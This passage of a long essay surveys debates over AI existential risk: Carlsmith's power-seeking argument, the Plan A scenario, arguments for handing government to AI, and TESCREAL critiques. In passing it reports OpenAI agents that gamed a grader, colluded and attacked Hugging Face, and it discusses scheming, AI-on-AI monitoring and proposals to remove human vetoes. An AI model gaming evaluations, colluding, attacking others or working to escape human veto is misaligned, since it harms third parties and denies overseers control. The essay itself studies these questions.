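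"Awareness" is a confusing word because it can mean having information or having experiences. Carlsmith's argument requires systems that can predict what power would let them do. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds that some may know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A system could use all this information without feeling anything. Nobody had to settle whether the agents at OpenAI were conscious to see that they attacked another company because of plans based on how they thought the grader worked.

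Carlsmith originally estimated about a 5% chance that his scenario would happen by 2070, so he clearly does not consider it inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues come closer to Vinge when they write that those who resist the pressure to replace people will eventually lose out to those who don't. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this. But they call the outcome a substantial risk and propose ways to reduce it, so they don't treat it as certain either.

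Neither argument assumes that people should become posthuman, but both need some view about what would make the future bad. Carlsmith loosely follows the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, which resembles Bostrom's and counts any new kinds of moral agents as part of humanity. He thinks sharing power with AI systems might eventually be right, provided that people choose it knowingly instead of having it forced on them, and he does not claim that people have a deep right to rule these systems forever.

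A successionist who trusted the machines to create something better could accept his first five premises but reject the sixth. Someone who wanted people to stay exactly as they are could accept all six, since they would have just as much reason to object to machines taking power by force.

The idea of lost potential matters more to the milder version of gradual disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but can no longer direct the economy towards ends they have chosen. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an enormous loss, but someone who cared only about comfort might accept or even welcome it. In the extreme version, people can no longer afford food, which anyone can object to without a theory of humanity's potential.

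## Handing power to AI by choice

Supporters of a handover want people to choose to let AI govern once there is good reason to trust it. This differs from gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence without anyone deciding that they should. Critics of a handover object that people would no longer govern themselves, and that hardly anyone has asked them whether they want this.

### Plan A

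The most detailed scenario of this kind is *AI 2040*, by the non-profit AI Futures Project. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted that the race between AI companies would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The new scenario, Plan A, delays superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and his five co-authors recommend the plan but don't expect governments to adopt it. They intend the later events in the scenario as predictions of what would follow if governments did. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo and his co-authors think people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it.

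ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese news report, sets out the timetable.

| Date | What happens in Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to pause new models. Existing models stay in use. |
| By 2030 | Most countries join a consortium that manages AI development. |
| 2030–2035 | Governments hold AI at the level of top human experts. By 2035 it does about 85% of all work. |
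| 2035–2039 | The limit stays while researchers learn to train honest, altruistic AI and to verify that they have succeeded. |
| From 2040 | If the AI proves safe, governments relax the limit, and AI systems check each new generation. Control of infrastructure and the armed forces passes to AI. |

By 2035 the economy is doubling roughly every year, and each American receives about a million dollars a year from the government's income from AI and robots. So people are very rich and mostly out of work several years before they give up control of the army.

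The plan makes all AI research public, so that governments can see what companies are doing and dozens of companies can catch up with the leaders. Kokotajlo and his co-authors fear that otherwise, even if alignment succeeds, a few people, or just one, could command the world's only superintelligences for months.

Governments would enforce the deal through "mutually assured compute destruction", the ability to disable each other's AI computers. The research institute Forethought gives an example in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, in which the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, next door to China, and its chips need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. If China caught the United States cheating, it could stop the chips.

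If the deal collapses after a pause, it could set off a much faster intelligence explosion than would have happened without the pause. Forethought calls this the "dry tinder" problem. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% without Plan A, 2% if the plan holds and 50% if it collapses. The plan then lowers the overall risk only if the chance of collapse is below about 17%. Someone who thinks extinction is 99% likely without the plan should accept almost any chance of collapse. Support for the plan therefore depends heavily on how dangerous one thinks the present course is. ITmedia reports that the people who wrote the plan put the probability of human extinction from AI at 10–30%.

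Until 2040, governments can still refuse to go further. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an *80,000 Hours Podcast* interview, Kokotajlo wants to keep things reversible, and the pause could continue indefinitely if researchers had not solved alignment. He doubts they will solve it in time. Once AI systems command the armed forces, though, people could take power back only if those systems let them. Threatening to destroy data centres would no longer help if the systems in them controlled the weapons.

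### Alexander's letter to Pinker

Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, calls it a wish list in *Introducing Plan A*. In October 2026 he published an open letter challenging the psychologist Steven Pinker to a debate. Pinker doubts that a superintelligence would want to kill everyone. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes a passage in which Alexander contrasts giving scientists the time and resources to solve alignment with banning smarter-than-human AI forever and accepting "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave".

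The philosopher Émile Torres reasonably takes this to mean that never building superintelligence would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. Other readers went further and accused Alexander of preferring human disempowerment, but the quoted passage doesn't specify who should govern afterwards. Its weakness is that it omits the option of a ban that ends once people have met certain conditions, which is closer to what Plan A proposes.

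Alexander is more explicit in his essay "Against Against Handover". In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes him saying that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. He suggests telling it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

### The case for handover

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a blogger's personal guest post for Forethought, gives a fuller argument. The post argues that developers can aim to make an AI compassionate and honest, whereas evolution shaped people without regard to morality. An AI could also become far more intelligent than any politician and make decisions quickly enough to cope with very rapid change.

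Bentham's Bulldog adds that almost every past society committed serious moral wrongs, such as oppression, needless wars and torture, so it would be suspicious if ours did not. For instance, people might create enormous numbers of conscious digital minds and ignore their suffering. Advice from an AI might not stop them, because people often keep doing things they believe are wrong.

The essay therefore favours AI that keeps reasoning about ethics over AI that preserves twenty-first-century opinions. The AI should follow objective moral truths if there are any, and otherwise act on a compromise between the views people would reach after ideal reflection, much as in Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition. A moral theory that half of humanity would come to accept would get half the seats in an imaginary parliament.

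Bentham's Bulldog guesses that such a compromise would have less than 10% of the value of the best possible world, and that a future without such guidance would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise, or less than 1% of the value of the best world. By these figures, a gamble with a 2% chance of the best world and a 98% chance of an empty one would beat keeping control. Bentham's Bulldog does not recommend that gamble and wants solid evidence of alignment first. Anyone who rejects the gamble must think the guesses are wrong or that something besides total value matters.

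Handing power to AI might also end dangerous competition. Rivals could otherwise waste much of the universe's resources fighting over them. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that rivals who are each convinced they are right might agree to let a wise AI decide, since each would expect it to take their side. But at least some would be disappointed, and they would have a reason to break the agreement unless the AI was already strong enough to enforce it.

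Another proposed agreement would preserve present human values near Earth by giving people full control of the solar system and a large share of other resources, while AI systems decided what to do with the rest of the universe. Most people care much less about distant galaxies than about Earth, so this would give them most of what they want. But like Moravec's plan for people to live on taxes from robot companies, the agreement would last only as long as the machines chose to honour it.

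Bentham's Bulldog argues that before a handover, the AI should have stable preferences, philosophical skill and far greater intelligence than people, and there should be strong evidence that it isn't scheming. It should also be willing to revise its values and have already made good decisions in less important roles, such as running a company. An early handover should include a legal way for people to take power back, comparable to a constitutional convention. Governments might also act only on plans that AI systems from several companies agree on, while investigators watch for collusion. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together against Hugging Face although each was supposed to work alone, which suggests that detecting collusion would be necessary and difficult.

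Bentham's Bulldog argues against letting people keep a veto over an AI's decisions, on the grounds that giving a beginner a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves would not improve his play. But government, unlike chess, has no fixed goal. A patient may refuse an operation even when the surgeon knows much more, because the patient has to live with the result. A veto also protects against an AI that only appears to be aligned, and people would want that protection most if they had made a mistake in testing the AI.

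Bentham's Bulldog thinks handover could happen gradually, through giving AI systems economic and political rights. If a million of them had the vote and their number doubled every year, they would outnumber 8.3 billion people after just over 13 years. Bentham's Bulldog sees granting these rights as an extension of the liberal tradition, which gives rights to everyone whose welfare matters. But one person, one vote is fair partly because people can't gain votes by copying themselves. If conscious AI systems deserved representation, a constitution could protect their interests without giving each copy an equal vote.

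### Self-government and the danger of conflict

Ruxandra Teslo, a writer who had recently moved to San Francisco, found a very different mood among people in the industry. An employee of a large AI company told her that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived. Teslo fears that people would live comfortably in a civilisation they no longer directed. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have agreed to such an arrangement. She also asks how people could ever establish that a godlike AI was benevolent.

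Bentham's Bulldog replies that democratic participation may be valuable mainly because it leads to good decisions. We already let elected representatives decide most things, deny children the vote and leave cancer research to experts. But voters can dismiss their representatives, children get the vote when they grow up, and patients can refuse the treatments researchers develop, whereas a permanent handover to AI would take away these forms of control.

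The dispute reached the heads of the AI companies in November 2026. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees believed humans would and should safely hand over authority to AI. Sam Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's top AI executive, had spoken out against ceding control. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calling government by AI "a bad idea". He pointed out that advocates of autocracy have always claimed it makes better decisions than democracy. He argued that even if they were right, people should not give up legitimacy and self-determination for efficiency or security.

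This argument against handing power to AI applies even if AI would govern better than humans, but its strength depends on whether self-government is valuable in itself. Someone who believes it is might still accept AI rule in an emergency if the alternative were extinction.

Amodei also distinguishes letting AI govern from letting it do particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a drug. This distinction may be hard to maintain, because if an AI drafts a country's budget and no official can follow its reasoning, a minister's signature adds little control. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz claims that the companies have no better plan than handover, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in charge by using AI to monitor other AI. His approach requires a limit on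 how fast AI improves, and he doesn't know a good way to set one.

Torres objects that supporters of Plan A have not thought enough about the transition, because an attempt to establish rule by AI could lead to war if nearly everyone opposes it. Torres is describing what might happen, and advocates only debate and persuasion. The danger resembles de Garis's war between Cosmists and Terrans. A plan to give AI the armed forces makes it worse, because opponents would know they had to act before the transfer. War is also possible without a planned handover. Plan A says that in an uncontrolled race, countries that feared domination might attack a rival's data centres before it could deploy a superintelligence.

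### What the public says

Torres writes that nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people oppose a takeover by superintelligence. Polls show widespread but far from unanimous opposition to building superintelligence soon, and few include questions about handing government over to AI.

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Its signatories range from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton to Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. The signatures show that the position has varied supporters, but they don't measure how common it is.

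The institute also commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for a ban, so its survey's wording deserves a close look. The 64% combines people who would never accept superhuman AI with people who might welcome a safe version, and the second group could include people who support handing power to AI.

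Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues surveyed 3,500 Americans across 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 63% supported banning AI smarter than humans, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. Legal rights need not include the vote, so people who support them may not support the route to handover that Bentham's Bulldog describes.

A 2021 survey by IE University in Spain came closer to the question. Its researchers asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Among respondents, 51% in Europe and 75% in China were in favour, while 60% in the United States were opposed. With an average of about 250 people per country, the national figures could easily be wrong by six points. The proposal would also have left most seats to humans, and some respondents may just have wanted fewer politicians.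 Still, the result suggests that some people would accept a political role for AI.

### When a chosen transfer is a loss of control

Four tests can help judge a handover: whether the people affected consented, understood what they were giving up, could have refused, and can take the power back. In the table, the central bank is an example of ordinary delegation.

| Transfer | Consent | Understanding | Refusal possible | Revocable |
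|---|---|---|---|---|
| A parliament lets a central bank set interest rates | Through elected representatives | Mostly | Yes | Yes, by passing a law |
| Voters give an aligned AI all power forever | From the majority | Possibly | Yes | No |
| Plan A after 2040 | Through governments, not all elected | Uncertain | Yes, but at a growing cost | Only if the AI systems cooperate |
| AI systems get the vote and outnumber people | To the rights, perhaps not to the result | Uncertain | Yes, at first | Only if AI voters agree |

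Consent is difficult to obtain on behalf of a whole species. A treaty between the United States and China would bind Chinese citizens, who cannot vote their government out, and people in countries that never signed. Consulting the public about details is not enough either. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* cites an exercise in which about 1,000 Americans helped revise the principles for Anthropic's Claude, but the company still decided whether and how to use their answers.

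Even a unanimous vote to hand power to AI would represent only the people alive at the time. About 130 million babies are born each year, so within 30 years nearly four billion people would have been born under an arrangement they never voted on. Parents make many choices for their children, but they do not normally choose a ruler their children can never remove.

People could give informed consent to handing power to a superintelligence without following everything it thinks, just as patients can consent to surgery without knowing how to operate, provided they know the main risks and what they may lose. Voters would need to know how strong the evidence of alignment was, and that they might never be able to dismiss the AI. If the AI's makers described a permanent transfer of power as a trial, the vote would not count as informed consent.

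People must also have a real option to refuse. According to Teslarati, Musk told *The Economist* in July 2026 that AI would probably surpass humanity's combined intelligence within about five years, and that humans might not remain in charge. He put the risk of extinction at 10–20%, but concluded that nobody could realistically stop the technology. If he is right about that, accepting AI rule would be resignation rather than consent. Plan A gives people more choice, because governments can extend the pause. But by 2040 people will have depended on AI for most work and much of their income for years, so withdrawing from AI would be very hard, even though refusing to go further may be easy.

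These three tests determine whether a transfer is legitimate, but whether people still have control depends only on whether they can revoke it. An AI that seized a government and could be removed the next day would have no right to rule, yet people would not have lost control permanently. If every adult freely and knowingly gave an AI power forever, human control would still end. The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery, because doing so uses their freedom to abolish it. The same objection applies to a permanent handover, which would also bind people who had not agreed to it.

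A legal right to take power back may not be enough. People would need independent information to know when to use it, officials who could run the country without the AI, and soldiers or machines that would obey them. The United Kingdom had the equivalent of all three, yet it did not leave the European Union until 2020, more than three years after its referendum. A society that AI had governed for a generation might keep the legal right but have nobody left who knew how to use it. People could test whether they were still able to govern by regularly taking over from the AI for a while.

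## Critics who trace AI risk to transhumanism

Torres's warning that a handover could lead to war is part of a longer argument. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that the companies racing to build advanced AI and many of the people who warn against it come from one family of movements, which grew out of transhumanism and, before that, eugenics. Scholars of religion trace the same hopes and fears to Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. There is a good deal of truth in both histories, but they don't establish whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

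### Seven movements and a eugenic past

Gebru and Torres set out their thesis in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), an article in the journal *First Monday*. TESCREAL stands for seven movements or beliefs. The definitions in the table mostly follow Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay critical of the thesis.

| Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome their biological limits. |
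| Extropianism | People should settle space and create or become many kinds of posthuman minds. |
| Singularitarianism | People will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. |
| Cosmism | Nearly the same as Extropianism. |
| Rationalism | People can learn to form truer beliefs and make better decisions. Yudkowsky founded the community. |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can. |
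| Longtermism | The effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. |

Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, journalists' investigations of money and connections between organisations, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, reports that they divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century. Its supporters tried to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to change people's traits within a single generation. Its supporters say they have dropped the old prejudices. Gebru and Torres doubt this, pointing to the movements' preoccupation with IQ and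 to support for Charles Murray, a political scientist known for his claims about race and intelligence.

Some of this history is easy to confirm. Julian Huxley, who proposed the name "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. If machine intelligence proved limited, Good hoped for specially bred men and women instead. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk listed "dysgenic" pressures among its possible disasters. He meant that less gifted people might have more children, but he thought evolution was too slow for this to matter. In 2023 he apologised for a racist message he sent to the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s.

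Eugenics is less closely connected to the fear of AI than to the wish to enhance people. In 1863, two years before Galton's first article on inherited talent, Butler predicted that machines would be humanity's successors. Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI doesn't rank people by intelligence. Offering people an enhancement drug they can refuse is also very different from sterilising them against their will. But the belief that cleverer people are worth more could persist even when enhancement is voluntary.

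### Why companies pursue AGI

Gebru and Torres wanted to explain why so many organisations treat artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an unquestioned goal. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, they trace "the normative framework that motivates much of this goal" to the British and American eugenics of the twentieth century. They accept that many people who work on AGI don't share these ideologies, as Jaiswal notes. But they claim the ideologies still drive the race to build AGI through the people who founded and funded it.

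The movements overlap considerably. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both wrote to the Extropians' list, and DeepMind's founders approached Peter Thiel for money around the time of a Singularity Summit. Ben Goertzel, the computer scientist who did much to popularise the phrase "artificial general intelligence", also wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010). Jaiswal lists Thiel, Musk, Altman, Marc Andreessen and Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz among the rich supporters. Gebru and Torres estimate that these and other current or former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the movements.

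It is harder to show that ideology caused the race. Investors may simply want a profit, and a machine that could do most jobs would be very valuable even to people who had never heard of Extropianism. The goal is also older than the modern transhumanist movement. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), who want researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's guiding goal, trace it to a 1955 proposal by John McCarthy and others. Transhumanist ideas probably help explain why a few founders started so early, when most investors saw little prospect of a return, but they explain much less about why large companies joined once the products sold.

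Gebru and Torres also argue, on engineering grounds, that nobody can design tests to show that an AGI is safe, because nobody can list everything it is for. Engineers can test a bridge, by contrast, because its designers know what it has to carry. Gebru and Torres recommend building systems with well-defined tasks instead, much as Drexler did. Their argument about testing does not depend on the history of eugenics. It also gives some support to the people they criticise, since a system that nobody can test properly may behave unexpectedly, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

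These critics also argue that talk of extinction helps companies avoid responsibility for present harms. A company can claim to protect humanity's future while it releases unsafe products and exploits the workers who label its data. This suspicion is reasonable for companies, which benefit from appearing responsible, but it applies less well to Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to stop those companies.

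### Torres on successionism and extinction

In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (6 October 2026), Torres objects that the word "successionism" draws attention to only one group of people who want to replace humanity, those who would let separate AI systems take over. Many people in Silicon Valley dislike that idea but hope instead for posthuman successors who are "extensions of us", created through enhancement, merger or uploading. In Torres's view, the two groups disagree only about which kind of successor should replace our species.

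In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), Torres had already grouped two of these routes, uploading human minds and building autonomous AI, under the name "digital eugenics". Thiel wants neither, since he would rather keep his body and make it immortal. When an interviewer asked him in 2025 whether the human race should survive, he hesitated for some time before saying yes.

Torres cites Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as examples of people who want posthumans but are not successionists. Altman signed up with Nectome, a company that planned to preserve people's brains so that later technology could upload them. Amodei has written that uploaded minds might someday help humanity "transcend its physical limitations", though he added that they carry risks. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out.

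The argument therefore depends on what would happen after posthumans arrived. Torres distinguishes a "coexistence view", on which posthumans and ordinary people live side by side, from a "replacement view", and considers coexistence wholly implausible. Torres argues that ordinary people would contribute nothing to a world run by posthumans, and would use up resources that posthumans could use for purposes they thought better. Bernal reasoned in much the same way in 1929.

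This is a good reason to worry about plans for posthumans, but it doesn't justify calling everyone who supports those plans "pro-extinctionist". Someone who wants coexistence and wrongly expects it to last has made a bad prediction, which is different from wanting people to die. Torres's reasoning also resembles the usual argument about misaligned AI, in which more capable beings take the resources that people need, so anyone who accepts this reasoning about posthumans will have trouble dismissing that argument.

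Torres is right that talk of extinction can conceal disagreement. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend longtermism, use "human" to include descendants of comparable moral status, even if they belong to another species or are not biological. On that definition, uploaded minds could replace every flesh-and-blood person without human extinction. Two people could therefore sign the same statement against extinction even though one would welcome a future that horrified the other.

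Torres agrees with the objection that an upload would be only a copy of the person. If so, even a voluntary merger by uploading would still replace humans.

### Salvation, immortality and the end of history

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, read the books of Moravec and Kurzweil as modern apocalyptic writing. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he found that they shared several features with ancient Jewish and Christian texts: dissatisfaction with the present world, confidence that a perfect one is coming, and new bodies for the people who will live in it. He also spent time among roboticists at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec had worked.

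Oliver Krüger traced a longer and more varied history in *Virtual Immortality* (2021), first published in German in 2004. That history includes the Enlightenment's belief in progress, theories of evolution and entropy, and the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who thought evolution was leading to a final "Omega Point". Krüger notes the religious parallels but doesn't call these ideas a religion. His caution seems right, since hope for endless improvement may come from secular ideas of progress as easily as from the Bible.

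Comparing individual texts shows how far the likeness goes.

| Religious text | Text about future minds | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Isaiah 11: nothing harms or destroys, because knowledge of God fills the earth. | Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*: intelligence spreads through the universe. | Isaiah's knowledge brings peace. More computing power need not. |
| 1 Corinthians 15: the dead rise and mortal bodies become immortal. | Moravec's *Mind Children*: a robot surgeon moves a patient's mind into a machine. | God raises the dead in Paul's letter. Moravec's patient relies on a surgeon and must still be alive. |
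| Revelation 13: a beast deceives the people of the earth. | Bostrom's *Superintelligence*: a machine behaves well until it can win. | The beast is evil. The machine may be indifferent to people, and researchers can look for signs of deception. |
| Revelation 20–21: God judges the dead and makes a new heaven and a new earth. | Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: a superintelligence kills everyone. | The machine judges nobody, and no paradise follows. |

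The parallel is closest for Moravec and Kurzweil. Moravec speculated that future computers might bring back the dead by simulating the past in enough detail. Vinge's claim that nobody can stop the Singularity also resembles a prophecy. Fisher and Severini criticise that kind of certainty without appealing to religion.

*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, extends the comparison to people who warn about AI. Millenarian stories predict a cataclysm followed by a perfect age, and the essay describes six typical stages: the world is corrupt, a prophet gives warning, hard times follow, humanity's survival comes into doubt, a higher power intervenes and utopia begins. In the AI version, the hard times are mass unemployment, and the saviours are the few researchers who can solve alignment.

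Thelot writes that in both stories the cataclysm is inevitable and "necessary for the arrival of paradise". That misdescribes the warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares think the catastrophe would prevent any good future, and that governments can avert it with a treaty. Kurzweil expects a wonderful future but doesn't think a cataclysm has to come before it. Thelot's six stages combine one group's hopes with another's fears, and few people accept all six.

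Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties, and mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the apocalypse. Failed predictions are a good reason to ask for evidence, but they don't show whether a particular warning is false. Nuclear weapons were real, for example, and people described nuclear war in apocalyptic language too.

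Suppose 90% of false warnings of global disaster and 80% of true ones have this apocalyptic form. Someone who gave a warning a 10% chance of being true should lower that only to about 9% after noticing its form. The religious parallel would be strong evidence against a warning only if true warnings rarely sounded like this.

The essay is stronger on the question of who would be saved. Uploading, life extension and escape to other planets may be available only to the rich, and AI systems already make more mistakes with some groups. Facial recognition, for example, misidentifies Black faces more often. These are fair concerns about any plan for a posthuman future, even if one rejects the comparison with Revelation.

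### Allies who disagree

Brennan grants that the TESCREAL label can be useful to outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI will be responsible for the deaths it could have prevented. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the world will soon become very strange, and that intelligent beings descended from us should spread to the stars. A newcomer to Silicon Valley may notice assumptions that its residents overlook, just as a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both want to choose leaders by voting.

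Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the seven beliefs as if they accepted the rest. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists, and some work to prevent pandemics and give a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets. The movements have also split over important questions. The Extropians distrusted central authority, for instance, while Yudkowsky now wants governments to monitor advanced chips everywhere.

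Brennan also thinks the quarrel between Torres and longtermists is mostly about facts. The philosopher Toby Ord, a longtermist, puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at about one in a thousand. Brennan argues that if longtermists believed nothing was more dangerous than climate change, they should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. They concentrate on AI because they think it is much more likely to kill everyone.

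That is true, but other people's views also influence such estimates. Someone whose friends, employer and favourite writers all expect superintelligence soon may give it a higher probability than the evidence supports, while someone whose friends all laugh at the idea may give it a lower one.

### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other concerns

Gebru and Torres's paper appeared during a quarrel between researchers in AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics mostly concerns present harms, such as biased decisions, invasions of privacy and AI's energy use, while AI safety mostly concerns loss of control. Häggström, who places himself mainly on the safety side, went through the literature expecting to find each group telling the other to be quiet, but found that such demands came overwhelmingly from AI ethics.

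The ethics researchers complain that fears about the future take attention and money from people whom AI already harms. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes existential risk as one of the "wishful worries", imagined threats that overshadow urgent problems. Häggström replies that such fears could either reduce or increase attention to ethics. Suppose safety receives 20 units of attention and ethics 80. If attention to safety doubles to 40 and the total stays at 100, ethics falls to 60. But if the alarm also raises the total to 130, ethics rises to 90.

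Häggström cites two preliminary studies. Erich Grunewald found that several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially over the rest of 2023, after the release of GPT-4 and two open letters about AI's dangers that spring. His comparison cannot isolate the effect of the warnings, because chatbots were drawing attention to every question about AI that year. In an experiment by Daniel Friedrich, people who had read about AI safety concerns showed more support for addressing AI ethics problems. Neither study is conclusive, but both count against the confident claim that fear of extinction takes attention and resources away from AI ethics.

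Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of "grievance archaeology" and criticizes how they quote Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton had said that humans being replaced as the most intelligent beings was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Gebru and Torres left out his last 14 words, which said that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent attention. Häggström calls the cut malicious. Whatever the motive, it makes Hinton sound indifferent to problems he had called urgent.

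He also concedes to Torres that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement about the risk of extinction and kept racing to develop AI. For years, suggesting a slowdown was almost taboo among safety researchers, who feared looking like Luddites. This began to change only around 2022. Torres predicts that once safety researchers believe they have solved alignment, they will join the accelerationists. That is plausible for Bostrom, who wants people to build superintelligence eventually, but not for people who would object to machine rule however well the machines behaved.

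### Reaching the worry by other routes

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake biting its tail. Chemists accept the structure because of later evidence, and the dream counts neither for nor against it.

The origins of a claim matter more when people can't check it and have to rely on somebody's judgement. Reviewers of Carlsmith's argument put the risk anywhere from one in five million to over 77%, and no experiment can yet show who is right. Ten people who give similar estimates because they all learned from the same blog provide little more evidence than one person would, and much less than ten people who reached the estimate separately.

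It therefore matters that Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell came to their views for reasons that do not involve becoming posthuman. Hinton, who helped to develop neural networks, said in 2023 that he had begun to think digital minds might learn better than brains, because many copies of a model can share what each has learned. Bengio said that ChatGPT made him expect human-level AI much sooner than he had before. In the first edition of their textbook, in 1995, Russell and Peter Norvig asked what would happen if AI research succeeded. Russell later argued that it is dangerous to give a powerful machine a fixed goal that may be slightly wrong, a point he traced to Norbert Wiener.

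The routes were not completely separate, however. *Tech Elite's AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (People of Color in Tech, 2023) reports that Gebru wrote in May 2023 that Bengio had fully aligned himself with the TESCREAL bundle, because he was writing about "rogue AI" and citing Bostrom. Russell has also discussed Bostrom's work at length. But citing Bostrom doesn't make someone a transhumanist, any more than using one of Galton's statistical methods makes someone a eugenicist. Bengio and Russell know enough about AI to judge Bostrom's argument for themselves. Their agreement is stronger evidence than another essay from Yudkowsky's circle, though weaker than if they had never read such an essay.

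Explanations of people's motives have the same limits. *Views on AI aren't binary – they're plural* (2023) reports the claim that elites worry about extinction because few other harms from AI would reach them. Selfishness may explain why billionaires notice that danger, but the danger could still be real. Häggström similarly suggests that some AI ethicists find it hard to take seriously a threat that would kill the privileged and the marginalised alike. He calls this part of his essay speculative, and even if it is true, it doesn't show that those ethicists are wrong.

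### Who sets the questions

The transhumanist origins of concern about AI risk are much better evidence about the research field than about the danger. The people who pay for research influence which questions get answers. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) found a significant increase in publications on AI safety from 2015. Elon Musk gave ten million dollars for such research in January of that year, a few months after he had read and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Neural networks were also improving quickly at the time, so the publication count can't show how much of the increase was due to money and ideas rather than technical progress.

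Donors' ideals can influence what they consider worth funding. Someone who counts a permanent failure to become posthuman as an existential disaster, as Bostrom originally did, will prefer research on building superintelligence safely. Someone who is content with human life has more reason to pay for research on permanently preventing superintelligence. The field's long reluctance to discuss a slowdown fits this pattern, though Häggström attributes it to fear for the field's reputation.

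In a 2024 ethnography of the field, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues observed its online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, as summarised by *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). They found a close-knit community, rooted particularly in effective altruism and longtermism, that relied heavily on trust and reputation and had an outsized influence on policy. They warned that it could become a monoculture, in which people share so many assumptions that nobody notices a mistake. An ethnography can show how such a mistake might spread, but it can't establish whether the community has made one.

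*Epistemic Norms* proposes that researchers be required to publish their materials and disclose how they tried to break their own systems, so that outsiders can check the results. This remedy doesn't depend on settling the field's origins. It would help more with tests of existing models than with forecasts about superintelligence, which neither researchers nor outsiders can check.

Posthuman ambitions may have helped to fund AI safety research, but they are hard to find in most of its peer-reviewed work. *Whose Safety?* (2026) compares 2,182 safety papers with 4,226 ethics papers from 2020 to 2025. Nearly three quarters of the safety papers are about how models work inside, how to attack them or how to train them to behave as intended. The catastrophes that feature in the public case for AI safety are almost absent. However, a count of papers misses influential arguments about catastrophe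 that often appear in books and blog posts.

In the same count, about 94% of safety papers use automated measurements, compared with 69% of ethics papers. About 1% of the safety papers study people, and 0.8% use evidence from systems in actual use. *Whose Safety?* connects this with neglect of the harm that AI does to Black communities. Relying so heavily on automated measurements is also a weakness by the field's own standards, because tests on a model alone can't detect how people gradually lose influence through what happens in offices, markets and governments.

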